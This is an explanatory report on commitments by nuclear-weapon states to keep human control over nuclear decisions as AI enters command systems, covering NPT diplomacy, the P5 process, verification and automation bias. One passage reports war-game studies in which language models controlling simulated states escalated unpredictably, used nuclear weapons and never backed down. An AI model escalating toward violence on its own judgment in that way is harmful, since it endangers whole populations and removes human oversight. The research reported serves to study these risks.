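3. **Ranking of options.** Software lists three responses for the president with the estimated losses under each. It ranks waiting for the radar last, because it assumes that any land-based missile still in its silo will be destroyed.
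4. **Decision.** The president reads the list and chooses the top option.
5. **Transmission.** The system encodes the order and sends it. The crews confirm that it is genuine and launch.

The ranking step is plausible. Kimball warns that some advocates of AI want algorithms to devise a menu of "adaptive targeting" responses for leaders. On a plain reading, the statements require a person at the following steps.

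| Statement | Sensor fusion | Threat assessment | Ranking of options | Decision | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, 2022 and 2026 | Only if "critical" | Yes, on almost any reading | Yes, on almost any reading | Yes, explicitly since 2026 | Yes |
| United States, 2026 | Someone in "informing", step unspecified | Same | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| China, 2025 | Not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly | Implied by "ultimate responsibility" | Probably, to stop unauthorised launch |
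| Russia, 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, the president | Unspecified |
| Britain, 2022 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, by political leaders | Unspecified |

The episode is consistent with the Biden–Xi sentence, because a human made the decision. Russia could also say that human judgement had been decisive. Only the P3 and American wordings give a critic clear grounds to object to what happened before the president saw the list. The government could still reply that an officer was involved, because one confirmed the attack. It is much more doubtful that the officer was in control, because the officer did not know about the radar assumption and had no time to ask.

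None of the statements specifies what a person must know, how much time they must have, or what they must be able to stop. Diplomats discussing autonomous conventional weapons have gone further. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report in which states say the people in charge need enough information about a system's capabilities and the situation it is operating in. The states say these people must also be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets, and interrupt it or switch it off. In the example, a rule like this would probably have required the software to show the officer that the radar had detected nothing. The nuclear-weapon states could borrow much of this list if they wanted to define their promise.

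Another gap is that a leader could decide in peacetime to switch on a system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the capital. A human would have made the decision, but months before the launch. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came fairly close to this, although it still left the launch to a few duty officers in a bunker. The Biden–Xi sentence arguably permits a fully automatic version, but the P3 formula does not, because no person would take part in executing the order.

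The other gap is control of the weapon after launch. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to navigate to a target on its own. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled in flight either, but it flies for only minutes, while an underwater drone could travel for much longer as the crisis changed. At the meeting on 1 May, Chile asked for effective human control over nuclear weapons "and their delivery systems", which is more than any of the five has clearly promised. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, including vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so a ban might be easier to agree now than later.

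### Why Russia rejects "meaningful" human control

In its reply to a UN resolution on military AI, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements. It also objects to technical standards of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

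Russia's stated reason is that international law does not clearly define these terms. This is a fair point about "meaningful", which could describe anything from pressing a button to understanding how a warning system produced its result. If a state accepted the word, other governments or a court could later decide what it had agreed to. Russia also insists that there are many ways to exercise human control, and it presumably wants to choose among them itself.

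But the objection also applies to Russia's own wording, since "decisive" is no better defined than "meaningful". Russia used "decisive" in a national report, however, where it remains the only judge of whether it has kept its word. Russia has also argued that talks on rules for military AI are premature because states have no common understanding of the subject. That argument is nearly circular, since governments normally reach a common understanding through talks. Su and colleagues report another explanation, that Russia wants to keep its options open in case AI gives it a military advantage. Both explanations could be true.

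Russia is less isolated on this than it may appear. In the talks on conventional weapons, Britain has argued that the right kind of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the United States largely avoids the word "control" altogether. These positions also leave a lot to national discretion. Pakistan, on the other hand, has said that it supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Its support costs it little in the NPT, which it has not joined. (Russia's objection to wording at the 2026 conference belongs to the history of that draft, told later.)

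### Why nobody can verify the promise

Countries can count each other's missile silos from space, but they have nothing similar to count when checking a promise of human control. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, partly because each could check the others with its own satellites and other remote means. Russia and the United States have fewer than 800 launchers each, China has an estimated 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, includes the difficulty of international verification among five principles that should guide the use of AI in nuclear forces.

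Software is invisible from outside, so a radar station looks the same whether an analyst or a program interprets its data. Inspectors could in theory examine the code, but engineers could replace it after the inspection. No nuclear-armed government is likely to let inspectors in, because knowing how its warning system filters data would help an attacker fool or blind it.

Records of exercises would not settle the matter either, because a log can show that an officer confirmed an alert after 90 seconds but not whether the officer weighed the evidence or just clicked. Inspectors would also need an agreed standard, which does not exist. Diplomats could solve that problem by negotiating a definition, but the others look much harder and would remain even if relations among the five were good.

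Governments can still check themselves. In 2022 the United States began an independent review of the safeguards on its nuclear weapons, and Su and colleagues want such reviews to examine failures in AI models too. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools in their command systems. Such reports would rest on trust, but a government that had detailed its arrangements would find it more awkward to change them quietly.

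Public testimony also helps a little. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it interpret vast streams of data. But outsiders cannot tell from this which of those streams feed into nuclear warning, or what an analyst can see behind the results.

### Is a person in the loop enough?

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". Most critics who agree with him start from automation bias. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that even people who control the final decision may fail to catch an AI mistake, because they stop watching the system closely and hesitate to overrule it. Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, warns in IPS's *The Impact of Artificial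 Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) that the time available to correct a false alarm could shrink from minutes to seconds.

In one well-known military case, during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. There were people in the loop, but they had very little time and the system had already labelled the jet a missile. The Patriot was not modern AI and the crew were not judging a nuclear attack, but the sequence of warning, label and hurried confirmation is uncomfortably similar.

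*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

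This suggests that training could reduce automation bias. Drawing broader conclusions would be risky, because the participants were members of the public whose mistakes had no serious consequences. Officers in a warning centre are much better trained, but they also have much stronger reasons to fear missing a real attack. The experiment cannot show which of these differences would matter more.

Experiments on language models address a different issue, the kind of advice a leader might get. Su and colleagues cite Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which put eight copies of a language model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers tried five models and three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some runs, in ways that were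 hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One model without the usual safety training was especially prone to violence, so the results probably depend heavily on how a developer trains a model.

That study had no human players to compare with. Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with language models simulating the same teams. Overall, the models' choices resembled the experts' quite closely, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models were also poor at representing different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to what it chose. A planner who used such a model to predict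 an unusual foreign leader's behavior could be badly wrong.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three more recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, although some reduced the level of violence.

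The 95% figure is not an estimate of what AI would do in a real crisis. It comes from only 21 games, and the models chose repeatedly how far to escalate, which may have led them to treat nuclear use as an ordinary move. They also had only the information the game provided, and developers have since released newer models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models will be more cautious. Payne's models were considerably more capable than those of 2024 and used nuclear weapons much more often, though the two games differ too much for a direct comparison.

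A bigger limitation of these language-model experiments is that they all let the models make the decisions, which the nuclear-weapon states have promised to prevent. Horowitz and Kahn studied people who received advice, but on a simple task with low stakes. None of the four studies tested how trained officers or political leaders respond to a simulated nuclear alarm when they have AI advice. Together, the studies make it plausible that a model could give escalatory advice and that a person might accept it, but they don't show how often both would happen or whether the same people would do better without AI advice.

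One remedy proposed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is to use several AI systems trained on different data, so that one bad data set doesn't mislead them all. But if they all receive the same faulty satellite signal, they may still give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make it harder for an officer to object. The Center also advises letting decision-makers check AI conclusions against independent sources. This addresses the problem more directly, but it takes time, which governments often hope to save by using AI.

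### The case for promising anyway

Some experts quoted by Su and colleagues think such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them. The United States proposed the P3 wording for a declaration on military AI in 2023, then dropped it while seeking other countries' support. Officials from non-nuclear-weapon states had privately expressed a different concern, that the wording might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

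Defenders of the promise mostly accept that it is incomplete. Vladislav Chernavskikh, one of Su's co-authors, told IPS that if the nuclear-weapon states formally recognised human control and explained what it means in practice, this could be one of the first steps towards reducing the risks. *Messages from Moscow* argues that many non-nuclear-weapon states want language on human control and that, if Russia is willing to make its own statement, this could be one of the few subjects on which NPT parties might agree.

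The stronger argument is that the promise rules out a system that can launch by itself, which is worse than automation bias. A person who trusts a machine too much may still hesitate, ask a question or notice that the radar is empty, and such a system removes that chance. The experiments partly support this view because they show that models making their own decisions can escalate for reasons that are hard to predict. The promise is also easier to turn into an engineering rule than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Kimball, for example, wants AI used for early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch systems, and wants to keep AI out of selecting nuclear targets. Foreign governments could not currently verify compliance with either rule, but the engineers who build a command system would know whether they were breaking it.

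## How the P5 process works and what it has done about AI

The five nuclear-weapon states have made similar promises of human control, and they could combine these into a joint promise through the P5 process. They have not done so. They have met in that forum several times since 2022, but their published notices of those meetings do not mention AI.

### Origins and working methods

The process began in September 2009 with a two-day conference in London on building confidence towards disarmament. Britain's defence secretary had proposed it the year before. Officials discussed how to verify disarmament, share information about doctrines, and cooperate after a nuclear accident, according to statements collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). In *The Potential of the P5 Process*, Countryman (2025),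 a former US assistant secretary of state, adds two political aims: to reassure the treaty's other parties and to prepare for the negotiations that Article VI requires. He recalls that most non-nuclear-weapon states welcomed the group, though some called it a "cartel" for preserving a monopoly.

The P5 process is informal, and the five take turns coordinating it, usually for about a year each. Because the five work by consensus, a single government can hold up a meeting by objecting to the date, the place, the agenda or the rank of the participants. The five had held ten formal conferences by the end of 2021. Undersecretaries and deputy ministers, whom diplomats call "principals", used to attend these. Experts met between conferences, and ambassadors in Geneva and Vienna had monthly lunches or coffees. Presidents and prime ministers have never met in this format.

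The P5 process has produced modest results. In 2011 the five set up a working group on a glossary of nuclear terms, which China later led, and in December 2021 they endorsed the glossary's second edition. The glossary would be a suitable place to define human control, but work on it has been slow. In 2013 the five also agreed on a common framework for their national reports. Russia and the United States made their 2026 promises of human control in such reports, so adding a shared heading on AI would be a fairly small step.

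Exchanges on doctrine have been the P5's most regular activity. Sahil Shah, writing about Britain in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), finds them useful for basic familiarity but largely static. Officials give formal presentations but do not test how the other states interpret or misinterpret their country's posture.

The P5 process's best-known product is the leaders' joint statement of 3 January 2022, which affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued that sentence jointly in the 1980s. According to Countryman, each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the original sentence, and the final statement has five paragraphs. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear-weapon states, called the sentence an important signal but objected to what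 it saw as a suggestion that disarmament depends on a better security environment.

The leaders did not mention AI, but two of their commitments are relevant to it. Each state said it would strengthen its own national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, which left safeguards on command systems to each government. All five also reaffirmed that they do not target their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. They made that commitment even though outsiders cannot verify it, so the difficulty of verifying human control would not by itself stop them from jointly promising to maintain it.

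### Meetings since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most contact between senior officials. Countryman wrote that by March 2025 the principals had not met for more than three years, and officials two ranks lower were meeting less often and only on nuclear posture and risk reduction. These lower-level meetings were still the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Some participants considered them more substantive than the senior meetings had been.

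| Term | Chair | Known meetings | Stated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2020 | France | Principals online, July 2021; Paris conference, 2–3 December 2021 | Doctrines, risk reduction, glossary, nuclear-weapon-free zones, fissile material, peaceful uses |
| 2022–23 | Probably the United States, from the order of rotation | Lower-level meetings, by Countryman's account | Posture and risk reduction |
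| 2023–24 | Russia | Riyadh, 29 February 2024; Geneva, 23 July 2024 | None given |
| 2024–25 | China | Dubai, 4 December 2024 | Doctrines |
| From September 2025 | Britain | Two by the time of its 2026 national report, the second in December 2025 | Doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce it |
| From summer 2026 | France | New York, week of 5 October 2026 | Doctrines and postures, according to diplomats |

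The entries for the Russian, Chinese and British terms come from those governments. The last entry relies on diplomats who spoke anonymously for *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), an article in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group.

AI may have come up in P5 discussions anyway, since a conversation about perceptions of strategic risk could easily include it and China had named it as a subject for the five in August 2022. But experts who follow the process closely don't think the five have done anything organised on AI. In March 2025 Countryman listed AI in nuclear command and control among the topics the five ought to discuss. Shah wrote in April 2026 of an "absence of structured P5 engagement" on AI, and Kimball reached a similar conclusion in July. Countryman chairs the Arms Control Association's board and Kimball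 is its executive director, so their accounts are not fully independent. No government appears to have contradicted any of the three.

Shah does report some movement on risk reduction more generally. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted agreeing to new measures, but in the months before the 2026 conference both were willing to discuss specific types of tools.

The five issued joint positions regularly until 2016, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026), but have since struggled to agree on them, and the January 2022 statement was the last. In March 2026, in the same European Leadership Network series, Countryman doubted that they could agree even to repeat that statement's most famous sentence. At the Review Conference, the P3 repeated it without Russia and China.

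### Why there is no joint promise

All five states accept that humans must decide on nuclear use. Su and colleagues, writing in October 2025, described this as an implicit norm among the five but knew of no formal high-level declaration by them. The five could probably agree on a short sentence stating the norm. The main obstacle is probably that issuing it would require them to deal with one another at a senior level, which each has reasons to limit.

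Some of the reluctance comes from the Western members. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Britain, France and the United States broadly followed a policy of "no business as usual" with Russia, and a joint declaration with Moscow would have seemed to break with that policy. Shah says this made Britain, as chair, cautious about expanding the agenda or inviting more senior officials.

The United States has mainly wanted to bring China into arms control. When New START expired in February 2026, the Trump administration proposed "multilateral strategic stability talks" instead of another treaty with Russia alone. A senior American official called taking these talks to the P5 the "next logical, natural step", according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. In Space War's fuller version of the report, the official added that the P5 was "only one possibility".

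The United States argues for five-way talks on the grounds that all five states have obligations under Article VI. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw made this argument in his opening speech to the 2026 conference, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). This is a sound reading of the treaty, but the administration has not published a detailed plan. At a hearing on 25 March, members of Congress pressed Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno on whether Washington had sought direct talks with Russia or China. According to Countryman, he could say only that it planned to engage through the P5 process.

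China refused the proposal. Its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference on 29 April that it was an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. In February, China's ambassador Shen Jian had rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia because China's arsenal was "not in the same league" as theirs. The gap in launchers is narrower than Shen implied, by Kimball's count, though some of the Chinese silos are empty.

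China apparently values the P5 process as a place to consult but rejects it as a place to negotiate limits on Chinese forces. In its statement to the disarmament committee, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked the five to continue implementing the January 2022 statement. China wants the states with the largest arsenals to cut first, which would create the conditions for the others to join. According to Countryman, China claims that taking part in the P5 process is an adequate substitute for direct security talks with the United States, which it continues to resist. A promise about AI would not limit Chinese forces, but if the United States presented it together with its strategic stability proposal, China would have a reason to refuse both.

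Russia's stated reason for refusing five-way talks is the condition of its relations with the West. After the conference, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the conditions for an "equitable" strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). At the conference, Russia and China had urged the United States to consider a Russian offer to respect New START's limits for one more year. Russia has long wanted any wider negotiation to include Britain and France, as five-way talks would, so its refusal suggests that the format is not its main objection.

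Britain and France support the American proposal. Britain "strongly" supported it in a speech to the United Nations, *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*. Their position is a little awkward because Countryman says both, like China, have been reluctant to join arms control negotiations until Russia and the United States make further cuts. Talks on launch notifications and transparency would require much less of them.

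The P3 have also used these meetings to press Russia and China. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that the American delegation to the 2025 Preparatory Committee contrasted China's "opaque" build-up with its own openness. The P3 made their promise of human control in a paper that also condemned Russia, so adopting their wording could look like accepting a standard written by rivals. That would help explain why Russia and China each made the promise in a separate document and in their own words, though neither has given this as its reason.

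The five can still agree. In 2019 they jointly opposed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and in 2026 they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome document. In both cases they shared an interest in resisting demands from non-nuclear-weapon states. Many of those states want the five to agree on human control, but none of the five loses much by delaying an agreement.

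### The pledge of May 2026 and what followed

In their joint statement at the 2026 conference, the P3 promised to "seek to generate new momentum within the P5 process". According to the United Nations transcript, they said they would do their utmost throughout the consecutive presidencies of Britain, France and the United States. If each presidency lasts about a year, the pledge runs until roughly mid-2028, the year of the next Preparatory Committee. The P3 linked the pledge to Article VI and called on all five states to engage in good faith on their commitments. In the same statement, they repeated their promise of human control but did not propose that the five discuss it.

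France took over as chair in the summer. Its foreign minister had announced on 27 April that France would urge the five to discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. AI could come under risk reduction, but France did not list it separately.

The five then met in New York in the week of 5 October, on the fringes of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. They did not publicise the meeting, and when the Arms Control Association reported on it in November, none of the governments had said publicly what they discussed or agreed. Secrecy is not necessarily a bad sign, since Countryman had advised the five to spend less time on communiqués so that they could talk more openly, but because of it outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge has changed anything.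 With one known meeting in the first few months of the term, the group has met about as often as it did when Russia and China convened it.

The United States meanwhile made part of the French agenda harder to pursue. On 8 October, in the same week as the P5 meeting, Yeaw gave a public presentation at the UN that several diplomatic observers described as "confrontational". He repeated the accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test in June 2020 and reaffirmed an older, contested one that Russia had tested in secret. The American mission had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" when it announced the event. France wanted the five to discuss that treaty's entry into force. The P3 had also proposed in May that the five work on better ways of detecting tests. Yeaw's criticism of the treaty's verification system could be an argument for such work,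 but accusing China and Russia was a poor way to get them to take part.

France, which chairs the P5 process, has its own dispute with Russia over nuclear cooperation in Europe. In March President Macron announced a strategy of "forward" deterrence, which could allow France to station nuclear strike aircraft temporarily in other countries. By June ten European states were consulting France about nuclear cooperation or planned to. On 28 October, Russia's embassy accused France of undermining nuclear arms control by drawing non-nuclear states into these talks, according to RIA Novosti's *Посольство России обвинило Францию в подрыве контроля над ядерным оружием* (2026). The complaint did not concern the P5 process.

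Direct talks between Washington and Beijing may matter more than the P5 process. In September American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration had been quietly talking to China about its arsenal and the alleged test. In October CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but senior Chinese officials denied having proposed them. China made its only joint promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when the two countries' presidents met in 2024, so a bilateral summit could plausibly produce another before the P5 does.

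### Proposals for joint action

Kimball's proposal is the most ambitious. He wants all nuclear-armed states to commit, "either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement", to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would also build automatic "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that a human had not approved.

A binding agreement would survive a change of government better than a national policy does, but it would need definitions, and Russia objects to putting most of the available ones into international agreements. Ratification is another problem, since the United States has never ratified the test-ban treaty and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Coordinated action avoids both problems because each government could announce the same rule on the same day without signing anything. Kimball does not want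 to wait for the five to negotiate as a group, and warns that five-way talks could become "a formula for further inaction" if they replaced American talks with Russia and with China.

In 2025 Countryman suggested an easier step, which was to extend the 2024 agreement between the United States and China to the whole P5 and then put it into practice. This joint statement probably has the best chance, because China has already accepted the wording, Russia's own promise is compatible with it, and the P3 have promised more. The risk is that the five would settle on the narrowest existing promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the P3 could later cite it when asked about warning systems. The five could avoid this by describing the statement as a minimum and keeping the broader national promises.

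Countryman also proposed changing how the group works, with nine or ten meetings a year, each on one main topic, no veto over the agenda, and a final session for the principals. A year later he concluded that neither China nor Britain had shown the necessary ambition as chair. His plan relied on a determined chair to overcome the other members' reluctance, but a chair has little power to do that in a group that works by consensus.

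Su and colleagues propose several options that do not require the five to define human control, along with others that do. One of the former is a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. This is harder than it first appears, because Russia would presumably have to give up its Poseidon drone or insist on an exception. Su and colleagues also suggest that states which already cooperate on strategic matters develop common methods for assessing AI risks. This might suit the P3, or perhaps Russia and China, but it would not lead the two groups to work with each other.

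Rules of behaviour might be easier to verify than limits on software, because a navy can see when a drone comes too close but cannot see what software an adversary uses in a command centre. Su and colleagues point to two Cold War agreements, of 1972 and 1989, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set procedures for avoiding dangerous encounters between their armed forces. China and others are developing uncrewed vessels, and similar rules could apply when these operate near missile submarines. The rules' weakness is that they would not cover nuclear command and control itself.

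Better crisis communication also seems practical. Washington and Moscow have risk reduction centres that work around the clock, but some pairs among the five have nothing comparable, and no channel connects all five. Su and colleagues want states to adapt the existing hotlines to the risks from AI. Shah worries that AI makes it harder to trust that a message is authentic, so he wants the five to map their current channels and build backups that can survive technological disruption. In 2022 the P3 offered to improve these links, and the work would not require any government to reveal how its warning software functions.

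On AI, Shah proposes that the P5 states include technologists in their delegations and perhaps set up a working group for the next review cycle. The group would first develop a shared understanding of how AI affects crises, then minimum standards, including for "meaningful human control". Russia has rejected that phrase elsewhere, so a group that began with the standards could fail at its first meeting. The group would do better to begin with descriptions, as Shah also recommends for risk reduction. Each state could explain which steps between a warning and an order it reserves for humans, and the others could say what they understood.

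As an easier step, he also suggests that each government publish official translations of its main doctrinal documents in all the working languages of the P5. If Russia published official translations of its national report too, other governments would at least know whether its leaders promise "control" of nuclear weapons or only "oversight".

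## What non-nuclear states have asked for in working papers

Non-nuclear-weapon states are not part of the P5 process, so they make their requests about AI in speeches and working papers at the treaty's review meetings. The requests are fairly modest. Most governments that raise the subject want the nuclear-weapon states to declare that humans will control nuclear use, and to discuss the technology with other states. The demand to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether comes mainly from campaigners.

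### From a paper to a draft

The sponsors of a working paper hope that the chair of a Preparatory Committee will use their wording in a summary or recommendations, and that the president of the Review Conference will then copy it into the draft outcome document, but the wording can be dropped at either stage.

There was little text on AI from 2022 to reuse. The draft that failed that year called for more regular dialogue on emerging technologies, according to *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026), a commentary by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

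The 2023 session left no record to build on because Iran, backed by Russia and Syria, kept the chair's summary out of the documents. They thought it was biased against Iran and towards Western positions, a complaint unrelated to AI. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes this as a new low. Its editor, Ray Acheson, had little sympathy for the states that protested, because they had themselves blocked more meaningful outcomes before.

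In 2024 the chair, Kazakhstan's Rakhmetullin, published his reflections and also got a summary onto the record as a working paper, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024). He opened it with a disclaimer that it was not a consensus document, but Russia still insisted on a footnote saying so. The disarmament section has one sentence on AI, which says that "some States parties" supported further work by the nuclear-weapon states to keep AI and offensive cyber tools from multiplying nuclear risks. The section does not mention human control.

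In a chair's summary, "States parties" suggests general agreement, "many" suggests broad support, and "some" could mean a handful. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) shows delegations fighting over this wording on the last day of the session. The chair had circulated a first draft on the evening of 31 July, consulted the regional groups the next day, and sent out a revised text early on the morning of 2 August. Egypt's delegate described a familiar pattern in which a first draft reflects what most states said, the nuclear-weapon states apply intense pressure, and a weaker text reaches the floor. For example, the chair had revised a sentence encouraging the states with the largest arsenals to take special responsibility, attributing the call to only "some States parties". Brazil complained that the chair had quoted individual nuclear-weapon states verbatim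 while ignoring crucial parts of Brazil's own contributions.

Egypt asked the chair to return to his first draft if he published the summary on his own authority. He apparently did not, because several passages Egypt objected to are in the published version. Egypt and Brazil were arguing about disarmament, but wording on human control went through a similar process a year later.

### The Stockholm Initiative's paper

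The most detailed request on AI, the Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), came just before the 2025 session. Its fourteen signatories are Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Nine are allies protected by US nuclear weapons, while Kazakhstan is a party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021.

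This is the only one of the 42 papers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* with emerging technologies in its title. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025), a researcher at a New Delhi institute for air power studies, describes it as the first formal NPT document devoted to the subject.

The fourteen states argue that AI could lead people to misread a situation because of design flaws, biased data or algorithms, deliberate misuse, or the way a program might interact with a conflict already under way. They also warn that cyberattacks and attacks on satellites could falsify warnings or cut them off during a crisis. About as much of the paper covers opportunities, such as using AI to search satellite data for treaty violations or to model the effects of different cuts in arsenals.

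The paper concedes early on that managing these technologies "is not a direct implementation of article VI", though it can play a supportive role. A nuclear-weapon state that accepted the whole paper therefore could not cite that acceptance as proof of disarmament.

The recommendations most relevant to AI in nuclear command and control are that:

- the nuclear-weapon states commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons;
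- they discuss, in the P5 process and with non-nuclear-weapon states, how emerging technologies affect their command systems, and identify ways to reduce the risks "through a common framework";
- they refrain from attacking or interfering with one another's nuclear command and control, or any other state's;
- all parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, report regularly on the concrete steps they take against these risks;
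- nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so commission an independent "fail-safe" review of the safety, security and reliability of their weapons and related systems.

The United States had already begun a fail-safe review, and Alvira reports that it also tried to bring AI into the P5 process in March 2023. The pledge of non-interference is the most ambitious of the five and the hardest to keep, because some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces. As written, it would bind only the nuclear-weapon states, so it would not have covered Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian radar sites.

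The fourteen states ask for less on human control in their recommendations than in their discussion of risks. In the discussion, they want humans to decide on the "deployment or employment" of nuclear weapons, and they suggest a joint commitment covering decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use. In the recommendations, they ask only for human control over decisions to use the weapons. China had accepted roughly the same in its 2024 agreement with the United States, and the P3 had promised more in 2022, in a paper that the fourteen expressly welcome. The fourteen may have chosen the narrow wording because all five nuclear-weapon states could accept it, although they do not give a reason.

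### What the chair kept in 2025

Delegations said more about AI at the session itself, which opened on 28 April. Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" and wanted a coordinated strategy. Kazakhstan was worried about miscalculation and misuse. Brazil feared that AI in command and control could destabilise relations between nuclear powers and encourage them to expand their arsenals. The Holy See saw it partly as a question of moral responsibility, especially where command systems have autonomous components. Costa Rica thought the non-proliferation regime urgently needed to take AI and quantum computing into account.

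Several delegations asked for specific wording. South Korea wanted the Review Conference to call on all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the P3's broader wording. Indonesia asked for "meaningful and effective human control". The African Group expressed deep concern about "any attempt" to use AI in managing nuclear weapons. It added that states must keep "full and meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems" until they eliminate these weapons.

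The chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, issued draft recommendations on 5 May and a revised version on 8 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. The 5 May draft included "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, which is close to the African Group's language. China objected that the phrase was "poorly defined" and had no internationally agreed definition. Other delegations, including El Salvador, wanted more on the benefits of the technology. The revised version dropped "meaningful", and most of its paragraph resembles what governments had already written or said.

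| Revised recommendation, 8 May 2025 | Earlier wording it resembles |
|---|---|
| Increase awareness of the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies | Stockholm Initiative, almost word for word |
| Discuss how these technologies can benefit disarmament | Stockholm Initiative |
| "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" | African Group, though this is a stock phrase in NPT texts |
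| Nuclear-weapon states "must reaffirm" human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Stockholm Initiative, which has "should" |
| "and their delivery systems" | African Group |
| Take into account the need for an international law regime on emerging technologies | No counterpart in the Stockholm paper |

The result reads like a hurried compromise. The phrase "decisions to use nuclear weapons and their delivery systems" does not quite cover control over a delivery system after launch, a gap that matters for Russia's Poseidon drone. The paragraph also refers to emerging technologies without naming AI. The chair left out the Stockholm Initiative's more practical requests: fail-safe reviews, regular reports on technological risks, and non-interference with command systems.

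Still, this text was stronger than the one from 2024, in which "some" states had wanted more work on AI risks. The chair was now proposing that all parties tell the nuclear-weapon states what they must reaffirm.

China had the phrase it disliked removed, but the committee never adopted the paragraph on human control or any of the other substantive recommendations. The parties had come close to agreeing on a separate package to strengthen the review process, but a dispute among some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China, prevented agreement on the final day. Diplomats told Kuramitsu and colleagues that the dispute also ended efforts to agree on the recommendations.

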